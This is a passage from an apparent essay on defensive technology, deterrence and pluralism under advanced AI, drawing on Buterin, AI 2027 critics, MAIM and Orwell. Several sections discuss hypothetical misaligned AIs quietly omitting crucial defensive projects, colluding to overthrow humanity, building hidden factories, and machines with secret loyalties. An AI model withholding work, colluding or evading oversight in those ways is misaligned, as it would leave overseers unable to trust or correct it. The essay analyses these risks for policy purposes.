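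Cryptography can also reduce the need for surveillance. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a voter can prove that she is a citizen without disclosing which citizen she is. However, Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports Buterin's concern that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private communication. If someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind a cipher, programmers cannot repair the cipher as they would a bug. Everyone who relies on it loses its protection at once and has to switch to a replacement before attackers take advantage.

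For physical defense, Buterin puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps working after an attack than on shooting down missiles. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. Local supplies of food and power could prevent many of these deaths. Similarly, satellite internet has helped keep Ukraine connected. Buterin thinks such tools are unlikely to be useful for offense. That is true of solar panels, but a government that expected most of its people to survive a nuclear war might take more risks in a crisis, as it might if it had good missile defenses.

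Buterin treats information defense separately because people often can't agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone condemns a thief who empties a wallet, but people disagree sharply about which political posts are misleading. He admires Community Notes, which lets Twitter (now X) users write corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve over notes that simply get the most votes. This makes it harder for one faction to control the corrections, although people who usually disagree can still share a mistake.

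A superhuman AI might be too persuasive for such systems. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. He accepts that universal adoption within a few years would be very difficult, but thinks it may be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and others who make the crucial decisions.

### Armor for the sheep

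Defenders can "armor the sheep" by making potential victims harder to hurt, or "hunt down all the wolves" by finding every attacker before they act. Armor has the advantage that no one has to judge who is dangerous. Buterin saw such judgments go badly in Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds public projects according to the preferences of many small donors. At his suggestion, donors could also pay to reduce the money a project received, and many people hated it. He concludes that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to bad behavior than to good, and that this is why even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about bad behavior to a central board. If he is right, a pluralistic order that had to find attackers before they acted would be under constant pressure to become less pluralistic.

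Armor has a different problem, which is funding. An open-source vaccine benefits millions of people who never paid its developers. In *d/acc*, Buterin supports new ways to fund public goods and proposes making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a financial reason to secure its computers. But it could not pay for the loss of a large part of civilization, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit would be far less than the harm, and insurers or regulators would probably have to set minimum standards.

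*My response to AI 2027* argues that these defenses can withstand a hostile AI only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, including defenses against disease and drones. The AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defenses at once. It also must not dominate public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin argues that, if the conditions hold, people can increase or reduce a leading AI's power to destroy everyone else. That power depends on the gap between the leader's means of attack and everyone else's defenses. Cleaner air, secure software, and rivals that stay close behind all reduce it. He therefore opposes plans to put one well-meaning laboratory far ahead, and he values open models because they spread the ability to defend.

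This is in some tension with Buterin's earlier views. In 2023, he doubted that many competing AIs could keep one another in check, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He had seen how much effort a balance takes in Ethereum, where the community, rather than market forces, brought the share of the most popular version of one key piece of software down from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. The balance may well be adjustable, but by his own account it tends to drift in the wrong direction.

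### Could the defenders keep up?

In the online discussion of Buterin's reply to his scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that the preference for armor might be the only policy conclusion in the reply that he disputed. He too would choose armor where it is feasible, and would choose hunting only where it isn't, as with murderers. Buterin had already said in 2023 that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain and that nobody wants to live in body armor. They therefore agree on the principle but disagree about superintelligence, where Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs must themselves be trustworthy.

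Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the strongest AI can be before its lead becomes dangerous. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings by then. Kokotajlo replied that a six-month lead is probably too long, because the stronger AI could find an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

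Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought that a six-month delay would be fine, since building physical infrastructure and carrying out an AI takeover would both take years. If the leader needs three years to build enough factories and drones to conquer the world, for example, a rival six months behind has two and a half years to use equally advanced AI for defense. But slow construction hinders defenders too. If the leader can make a deadly virus in one laboratory within weeks, a three-year plan to fit every building with air filters would finish too late. Davidson's argument is convincing for a robot army, but for a virus it is convincing only if most of the filters are already in place.

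In the same discussion, Abram Demski also objected that all the best AIs in *AI 2027* belong to one coalition, so the new defenses would come from the same systems they are meant to stop. Those systems could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor one. Demski doubted that having more companies would solve this, because all of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

As a check, Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo thought the AI could get away with leaving out the projects that would actually stop it if it funded many other impressive ones, since people would never agree that the omissions were sinister. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might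 cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that one of them might do better to expose the others in return for a reward, which humans could guarantee through their legal institutions.

Demski's objection is the most damaging to Buterin's position because it would hold even if no company had a lead. But it applies only to defenses that people have yet to get from untrustworthy AIs. A filter installed five years earlier works whatever a later AI's goals are. This favors starting early, as Buterin recommends, though the record is discouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. One missing product is weak evidence that people may not build a defense just because they can.

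Local defenses could prevent a sudden massacre, but a country that survived could still lose the war and fall under an AI's rule. Kokotajlo argued that even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat a military built with the combined industry of the United States and China.

### The race and the "good guys"

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, November 2026) returns to the subject of a decisive lead. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that people at AI companies should resign and warn the public if they think their employers are recklessly building something that could end the world. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, opposes this and wants to preserve what he calls Plan C, in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin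 replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both depend on "the good guys" getting there first.

The comparison leaves out Alexander's first preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that he still supports campaigning for a global pause. Buterin and Alexander may therefore disagree mainly about what to do if governments don't agree to one. Buterin's answer is to spread power more widely. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists broader defensive capacity, wider access to models whose weights anyone can download, and split model weights among his proposals. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so dividing them among several holders would presumably prevent any one of them from running it alone.)

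Open access carries a risk that Buterin's emphasis on balance can obscure. A downloadable model that teaches amateurs to make a virus could enlarge the pool of capable attackers within days, while the air filters that would protect everyone else take years to install. For risks of this kind, whether the defense arrives first matters more than whether it eventually wins. An open model that helps people find flaws in their own software is less of a problem, since defenders can start using it as soon as attackers do.

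### Technology and statecraft

The Course Correct uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the idea that safety is mainly a matter of speeding up defensive technology. It warns that, just as leaders before the First World War put too much faith in attack, a "cult of the defensive" now leads people to expect that innovation will make attacks so difficult and expensive that little else is needed. Its main objection is that a technology has no fixed effect on the balance between offense and defense, which the example of Countryland's border walls was meant to show. The essay concludes that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation."

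This criticism is only partly fair to Buterin. His first example in *My techno-optimism* of a problem solved by deliberate action is the ozone layer, whose recovery he attributes to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. He wants a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, and EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists international oversight among his latest proposals. He has never claimed that defensive technologies such as air filters will make governments trust one another. Still, his essays describe the technologies in much more detail than the diplomacy, even though he names militaries as the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects them to seek exemptions from any rules.

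The Course Correct also accepts that defensive technology is very promising in some cases, especially in biology. Regulating every benchtop machine that can make DNA is hard, but giving everyone easy access to vaccines and treatments would make it much harder for anyone to cause a pandemic. Diplomats can't negotiate with a lone terrorist, so defensive technology may be the best available protection. Rival governments do negotiate, and one side's defenses can alarm the other. Spending on vaccines therefore mainly reduces the danger from individuals, while the danger from great powers depends much more on treaties, inspections and alliances.

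## Deterrence as a way to keep many powers without defense dominance

Deterrence may provide an exception to the first conditional, which holds that only central control is safe if offense dominates. Even if nobody could stop an attack, fear of the response may keep anyone from launching it. The Cold War superpowers could not protect their cities from each other's missiles, yet neither attacked the other. Blagden (2021) argues in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that competition between states is permanent, but becomes war only when a government expects to achieve its political goals by attacking, with acceptable losses. On this view, easy attack makes war more likely because it weakens deterrence. Many powers might therefore coexist even where attack is easy, as long as something else keeps deterrence strong.

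### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial persuades an attacker that the attack will probably fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades them that even a successful attack will leave them worse off. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on AI rivalry, gives weapons for a threatened ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions as an example of punishment. In the case of Taiwan, anti-ship missiles along the coast would be denial, and sanctions on China after an invasion would be punishment.

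Denial is close to ordinary defense, so where offense dominates, deterrence has to rely mostly on punishment. That is a disadvantage, because strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate. Punishment also depends on what the attacker believes. An article from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2025) summarizes Henry Kissinger's view that deterrence combines power, the will to use it, and the aggressor's belief in both. Deterrence fails if any of these is missing, so a country with a large arsenal and every intention of using it won't deter an enemy who thinks it is bluffing.

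### Why two defenseless rivals did not fight

Bostrom reports a common view among nuclear strategists that the standoff between the superpowers had become more stable by the mid-1960s, when both had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Until then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. The superpowers' arsenals peaked later, in 1986, at about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

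Submarines were especially useful because an attacker could not expect to find them all at once. For a time, the United States also kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, but this was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Missiles in hardened silos can survive an attack too, but a country with enough of them to be sure of retaliating may also have enough to destroy the other side's missiles.

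Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the attacker would face retaliation about two times in three. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a government must stand to gain before a first strike makes sense:

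V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If I is negligible, the gain needed to justify an attack is 1.9 times D when π is 35 per cent, but only about a tenth of D when π is 90 per cent. Since D could include the loss of most of a country's large cities, it is hard to think of a gain that would justify an attack at 35 per cent.

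The formula assumes that a country is safe if it waits. If it isn't, fear can be a sufficient motive even when there is nothing to gain. Let q be the chance that the rival will strike first, and suppose that this would also cause damage D. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × D and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − π) × D, so attacking is better whenever

q > 1 − π

When π is 35 per cent, a government would prefer to strike first only if it thought an enemy attack was more than 65 per cent likely. When π rises to 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and each side knows that the other is making the same calculation.

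Bostrom calls this kind of situation a "safe first strike". Besides submarines that are easy to track and warheads that are easier to disable, he imagines technology that makes missile launches very hard to detect. A government that could not protect its missiles would then also be unable to fire them before the enemy's arrived. This kind of deterrence requires cities to be vulnerable and weapons to survive a first strike. Cities are defenseless in both the stable and the unstable version of the Cold War, but only in the stable version would enough weapons survive to retaliate.

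It is unclear how much deterrence contributed to peace during the Cold War. Some scholars think avoiding nuclear war took a good deal of luck, and the superpowers may have had little wish to fight each other anyway. The Cold War is good evidence that rivals can coexist without being able to defend themselves, but weak evidence that they can do so reliably.

### The attacker's dilemma

People who work in security often talk about the defender's dilemma, in which the defender has to stop every attack because one success is enough for the attacker. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, the IRA declared that it had "only to be lucky once". In the reverse situation, the attacker's dilemma, an intruder in a computer network may have to take many steps undetected, while the defender needs to notice only one. If each of ten steps has a 15 per cent chance of setting off an alarm,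 the intruder remains unnoticed only about a fifth of the time.

An alarm that comes too late to stop an attack may still allow somebody to punish the attacker. A self-interested attacker will then weigh the gain from the attack against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Large plots are often easier to detect, partly because more people know about them. If each participant has a 2 per cent chance of giving a plot away, a plot by a hundred people leaks 87 per cent of the time and a plot by five people only 10 per cent of the time. A technology that lets fewer people cause a catastrophe therefore also makes their plots harder to discover.

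Cryptographers have an exact version of this reasoning. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider people who don't trust one another but want to compute something together, such as an election result, without revealing their private information. Most earlier work assumed either that participants would follow the rules, though they might try to learn others' private information from the messages they received, or that they would cheat in any way they could. Protecting against determined cheats is possible but takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell add a middle category, "covert" adversaries, who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. They think many companies, politicians and diplomats fit this description.

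Their guarantee depends on a number ε between 0 and 1, which they call the deterrence factor. If an adversary's strategy can cheat successfully with probability p, the honest participants must catch the adversary with probability at least

ε × p

The requirement has to be proportional to p, because if someone cheats in only one run out of a hundred, nobody can catch them in half of all runs. The system must also almost never accuse an honest participant, and the honest participants must all agree on who cheated, since otherwise they could not punish anyone.

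Random checks can make ε high with modest extra work. In one of their protocols, one participant prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation. The other opens all but one to check that they are correct, then uses the remaining copy. If one of ten copies is false, it escapes the check one time in ten. Once the protocol's other safeguards are counted, ε is about 0.9 with ten copies and 0.5 with three.

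The model doesn't specify what an adversary gains or loses, but these are easy to add. Let G be the gain from cheating and L the penalty for those who are caught. Aumann and Lindell distinguish between systems in which a cheat can keep the gain even after detection, like a bank robber who goes to prison but keeps the money, and stricter systems in which detected cheats get nothing. Cheating does not pay if

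- ε × L > G, when detected cheats keep the gain
- ε × L > (1 − ε) × G, when they lose it

If ε is 0.9 and the gain is $1 million, the penalty must exceed about $1.1 million when cheaters keep the gain, but only about $111,000 when they lose it. Victims of an attack may therefore do better to reverse the attacker's gains than to threaten a much harsher punishment.

An attack can also be certain to succeed and still not be worth attempting. Imagine a government that could black out a rival's power grid at almost no cost, with no chance of failure. It values the result at $10 billion. But there is a 30 per cent chance that the victim will work out who was responsible and respond with sanctions and counterattacks that cost $50 billion. The expected value of the attack, in billions of dollars, is

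10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5

Offense dominates on any measure of the cost ratio between attacking and defending the grid, but a government that cares about its own losses will not attack it. If the chance of identifying the attacker were only 10 per cent, the same attack would be worth $5 billion to that government. The victim could therefore make itself safer by getting better at identifying attackers, even if it could not protect the grid.

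### Where deterrence fails

The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind being punished, such as the apocalyptic residual. Denial might discourage some of them, since someone willing to die in a massacre may not be willing to die in a failed attempt. But denial is little help where attacks usually succeed.

Anonymity weakens deterrence even for attackers who fear punishment. If a victim can identify the culprit only half the time, the expected penalty is half as large. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models a defender who faces several potential attackers, has only unreliable evidence of who is responsible, and wants to punish only the guilty. In this model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and become more aggressive too. For example, if three hostile states each carry out a third of all attacks, an unexplained attack has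 a 33 per cent chance of coming from each of them. If one state increases its attacks until it accounts for 80 per cent of the total, the chance for each of the others falls to 10 per cent, even if they attack as often as before.

Better detection can make this worse. A country might learn that an unexplained power cut was an attack without learning who did it. If such cases make the country less sure whom to blame, it may hesitate to punish anyone, which would give every potential attacker less to fear.

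Some people who expect superintelligent AI doubt that the threat of retaliation could restrain it. They argue that such an AI, or a person who controlled one, could build factories underground or in space, where rivals could not watch them, and attack after inventing a weapon nobody had foreseen. The AI would not need human accomplices, who might reveal the plan. If hidden copies of the AI survived, destroying its known computers would be only a minor loss to it.

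A hidden submarine protects a country's ability to retaliate but not its cities, so the government still has a reason for restraint. An AI with hidden factories might have nothing comparable to lose. This is a strong objection to relying on deterrence if the AI can build those factories in secret. At first, though, it would probably depend on data centers, power stations and chip factories that rivals could find and destroy. Deterrence is therefore more promising before anyone has built a superintelligent AI than afterward.

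A war could start by accident even if every government wants peace. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Each additional nuclear power creates more opportunities for such mistakes, because any two powers might misread each other. Two powers form one pair, nine form 36 and twenty form 190. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental war every year, the total risk would be 0.01 per cent a year with two powers and 1.9 per cent with twenty. This exaggerates the difference, since many pairs would be allies or have no quarrel. But it suggests that deterrence may be too dangerous when there are many nuclear powers, even though it worked for two superpowers.

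### Deterring bids for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to the period before anyone has superintelligent AI. It describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that tries to gain sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the strategy relies on preventing them from getting dangerous capabilities.

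MAIM depends on AI projects being easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they are. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If they are right, offense dominance in sabotage could help keep any one state from ruling the others, which is nearly the opposite of what the first conditional suggests.

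The main criticism is that states cannot enforce a red line if they can't tell when someone has crossed it. MIRI points out that AI capabilities improve gradually and across many tasks at once, so a country could approach fully automated research in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that the proposal understates the difficulty of detection. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that a sabotaged state would struggle to identify the attacker and might be unable to retaliate.

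Sabotage might also only delay a project. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue more slowly.

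Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, a state that continues still has a 10 per cent chance of success, which it would give up by stopping. It therefore has a reason to stop only if continuing has other disadvantages, such as wasted money or a greater danger of war.

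Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. States would sabotage a threatening project in advance rather than retaliate for an attack, so nobody would need a second-strike force or have to identify a culprit. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. A state that pressed ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions.

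Sabotage can deter a government even if nobody could tell who was responsible, because it works mainly by denial. A government may be reluctant to start a project that somebody will probably wreck. The defense of vague red lines is less convincing. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, but rivals would have to detect a recursion inside another country's computers while it was under way. A government that wasn't sure whether a rival had started one might attack too early, just as fear can lead to a nuclear first strike.

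Even successful deterrence might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising but would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want MAIM to hold for some years while states develop a system they can verify. MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centers. These are easier to monitor, though limiting them would also delay some benefits of advanced AI.

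### When offense dominance leaves room for many powers

Deterrence can let many powers coexist under offense dominance if the potential attackers are few, others can identify them, and they have something to lose that they cannot hide. The power of the weapon matters less than one might expect, because these conditions can hold for hydrogen bombs but might not hold for a much less destructive virus that an amateur could make.

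| Threat | Who could attack? | Could others identify them? | Could others deter them? | Is there room for many powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles, with secure second-strike forces | A few states | Usually | Yes, by retaliation | Yes, but with a continuing risk of accidents |
| Nuclear missiles, with a safe first strike | A few states | Usually | Not if the first strike destroys the victim's arsenal | Only precariously |
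| Cyberattacks by states | Perhaps dozens of states | Sometimes | Yes, if identification is likely enough | Probably, if victims can recover from the attacks that do happen |
| A bid for dominance through AI | Very few states or companies | Perhaps, if rivals can monitor the project | Perhaps before it succeeds, but probably not afterward | Perhaps for some years |
| Pathogens that amateurs can make | Possibly thousands of people | Often not | Not those who welcome destruction | Not through deterrence |

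For easily made pathogens, the first conditional still holds, at least until better defenses are available. For weapons that only governments can build, offense dominance alone does not show that central control is needed. But a threat can move from one category to the other. If a cheap new method let small groups make nuclear weapons, deterrence between governments would no longer be enough.

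## How defense dominance can protect tyrannies and secret weapons programs

In the second conditional, that pluralism is safe and freer if defense dominates, defense means protection from outsiders. But defenses that keep foreign armies out may do nothing to protect people from their own ruler. Freedom therefore depends on both the balance between a state and outsiders and the balance between a ruler and subjects.

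### Two balances

| | Subjects can resist their ruler | Subjects cannot resist their ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot conquer the state at a tolerable cost** | The United States around 1880 | North Korea today |
| **Outsiders can conquer the state** | Greek city-states before 338 BC | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge |

In 1880, two oceans protected the United States from invasion, and many of its citizens owned rifles as good as the army's. Greek cities such as Athens and Thebes relied on citizen soldiers who bought their own spears and armor, which gave them a strong position in politics, but Philip of Macedon defeated both cities in 338 BC. The Khmer Rouge faced little effective resistance from the Cambodians they starved and murdered, yet the Vietnamese army took their capital within two weeks of launching a full invasion in December 1978. North Korea deters invaders with nuclear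 weapons and with artillery in range of Seoul, and deters rebels with police and informers.

The second conditional is plausible for a country like the United States in 1880, at least for citizens who shared in its power. But defense dominance is just as compatible with North Korea's position, which is the worst for liberty because neither foreigners nor the population can remove the regime.

### Costly weapons and cheap ones

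George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Tanks, battleships and bombers therefore favor governments, while muskets and rifles favor the people. Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he wrote, provided there is no defense against it.

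Orwell recalled that before the atomic bomb was used, many people had believed a lone lunatic in a laboratory might soon be able to blow up civilization, much as in Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nukes. Because the bomb turned out to require an enormous industrial effort, Orwell instead expected two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, to rule everyone else and tacitly agree not to use the bomb on each other. They would live in a permanent "cold war", and the result might be "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". He thought a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the police state, but might also have brought back barbarism.

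Orwell was right that the strongest powers would avoid fighting each other directly, but he was too pessimistic about revolt. France tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later. The Soviet government fell in 1991 with more than 25,000 warheads. A ruler can't usefully turn a hydrogen bomb on a crowd in his own capital, so he needs soldiers who are willing to fire. Costly weapons therefore protect a ruler at home mainly when they reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs.

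The historian Carroll Quigley, in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), separates the two balances more clearly. He defines defensive superiority as the power to say "No" to an order and keep saying it. When defense is strong, political units tend to become smaller and more numerous. How free people are within each unit depends on whether the best weapons are "amateur" or "specialist". An amateur weapon is one that an ordinary man can buy with a year's savings or less and learn to use within weeks or months. Quigley's example is the Winchester rifle or Colt revolver of about 1880, which an American could buy for not much more than a hundred dollars.

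By this account, castles produced many independent powers but little freedom. Quigley dates one peak of defensive dominance in Europe to about AD 1000, when public authority had given way to private authority. A century later, the supreme weapons were the castle and the mounted knight. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and supporting each mounted fighter took the labor of more than a hundred peasants. Lords with castles could say "No" to a king, while their peasants had to obey them. A table from the foreword to Quigley's book, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, pairs "knight and castle" with feudalism and the mass armies of citizen soldiers after 1800 with democracy.

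In parts of medieval Europe, a serf who lived in a walled town for a year and a day could become free, because the townspeople controlled the gates. Whether fortifications protected freedom depended on who held them, so Buterin can admire the Swiss and reject the feudal lords without contradicting himself.

Quigley's theory fits history only loosely. He allows for a lag of up to a century between a change in weapons and a change in politics, and for several other distorting influences, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. He also dates the start of an authoritarian period to 1934, but many countries became democracies after the mid-1970s even though the best weapons were more expensive than ever. Cheap weapons also do not protect everyone. Quigley argues that amateur weapons favor majority rule, but an armed majority can oppress a minority. Black Americans in the South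 lost the vote in the decades after 1880, while rifles were still affordable.

### How a tyranny could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan examines how long a tyranny could last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He starts from a passage in Orwell's novel *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, its misrule provokes a revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

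Strong defenses rule out conquest, which has sometimes been the only way to remove a tyranny. Caplan points out that only crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would probably have ruled for life if he had followed his generals' advice to pursue a less aggressive foreign policy.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, even though their policies starved millions of people to death. Among their successors, Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy, and Gorbachev began reforms that ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union. Caplan argues that the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them, probably in large part because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and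 happier.

A regime can hide this comparison by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbors can remove it at little risk. Caplan sees this as a basic dilemma for totalitarian states, because openness causes their future leaders to lose faith and isolation weakens the state.

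Defense dominance could resolve the dilemma in the tyrant's favor, because a country that nobody can invade can survive being backward. South Korea's income per person is nearly thirty times North Korea's, yet the Kim family has handed down power twice. While technology is still advancing, such a regime must at least keep its defenses up to date, since a fortress that could stop the armies of 1850 would not have stopped the bombers of 1950. At technological maturity this problem would disappear, because a closed state that had reached the limit along with everyone else could never fall behind again. The lasting defenses that make pluralism attractive in the long term would also keep a closed tyranny permanently safe from invasion.

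Revolts and coups would remain possible unless the ruler could replace his soldiers and officials with obedient machines, like the robot army that Buterin fears. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of how AI could lead to totalitarian rule, includes AI systems with overt or secret loyalties among the routes. Machines with secret loyalties could serve whoever had planted their hidden objectives, so a dictator would have to fear them too. The audits that the overview describes for detecting secret loyalties would help protect a democracy from a coup, but a dictator could also use them to make sure that his machines obeyed only him.

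A tyranny can also end because its rulers lose the will to govern. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would do much to prolong totalitarian rule, because he thinks the main danger to it comes from secret skeptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans might expose them, genetic screening might exclude them, and much longer lifespans might mean that dictators rarely needed successors. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a more radical possibility, in which an institution records its goals in detail, has AI systems pursue them, and keeps many copies that can correct one another's errors. Its aims might then stay the same for millions of years, unless an outside power or a natural disaster intervened. Very strong defenses could prevent outside powers from intervening, even if the institution did not rule the world.

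Strong defenses prolong a tyranny more when the other routes to its fall are also closed. If each of Orwell's four routes had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of ending the regime in any year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 17 years. Ruling out conquest would extend this only to 23 years, and ruling out any three of the four would extend it to 69. The regime would be permanent only if all four were closed. Strong borders alone are therefore unlikely to preserve a tyranny forever, but they could do so in combination with loyal machines and unchanging goals.

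*Stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile for people choosing careers, ranks this risk somewhat below the most urgent ones because the path to it involves several unlikely steps. The regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, which is a good reason to doubt that one tyranny will last everywhere. But a regime content to oppress its own population behind secure borders can skip that step, so defense dominance may make a permanent local tyranny more likely even if it makes a permanent global one less likely.

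### The cost of being unable to intervene

About a quarter of Cambodia's population died in roughly three years of Khmer Rouge rule, according to the figures Caplan cites. The Vietnamese invasion ended the killing. If Cambodia's borders had been impassable, no foreign army could have stopped it.

However, Vietnam invaded largely because the Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnamese villages, not mainly to save Cambodians. If Vietnam's border had been impassable too, the raids would have failed, and Vietnam would have had less reason to overthrow the regime. Many governments condemned the invasion and let the deposed regime keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years. Governments often do not intervene even when they could. In Rwanda in 1994, they largely stood by during a genocide that killed about 800,000 people in a hundred days. A rebel army formed by exiles in Uganda stopped the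 genocide, so an impassable border would have kept out the only force willing to act.

Defense dominance would also protect people from foreign tyrants. Of the roughly six million Jews the Nazis murdered, fewer than 200,000 were from Germany. Most of the others lived in countries that Germany had invaded. If nobody had been able to conquer Poland, France or the western Soviet Union, most of the victims would have been out of the Nazis' reach, although the regime might have survived much longer. Stalin and Mao, by contrast, mostly killed people they already ruled. Whether defense dominance would save lives on balance therefore depends on whether the worst regimes are more dangerous to foreigners or to their own subjects. In either case, people in free countries would be safer, but they could no longer rescue people living under tyrants.

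### Weapons programs that nobody can inspect

Defenses that keep out armies can also keep out inspectors, spies and saboteurs. Behind these defenses, a regime could develop a weapon that defeats everyone else's. For example, it might create a virus that gets past existing vaccines and filters, and secretly protect its own people before releasing it. A pluralistic order that relies on strong defenses could therefore be destroyed by a weapons program those defenses protected. This goes further than the example of Countryland's walls, in which a defensive measure only made it safer for a neighbor to use a weapon it already had.

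The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the program's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. The case shows that a closed state can hide a very large weapons program for many years, though it doesn't show that such a program could overturn the balance between offense and defense.

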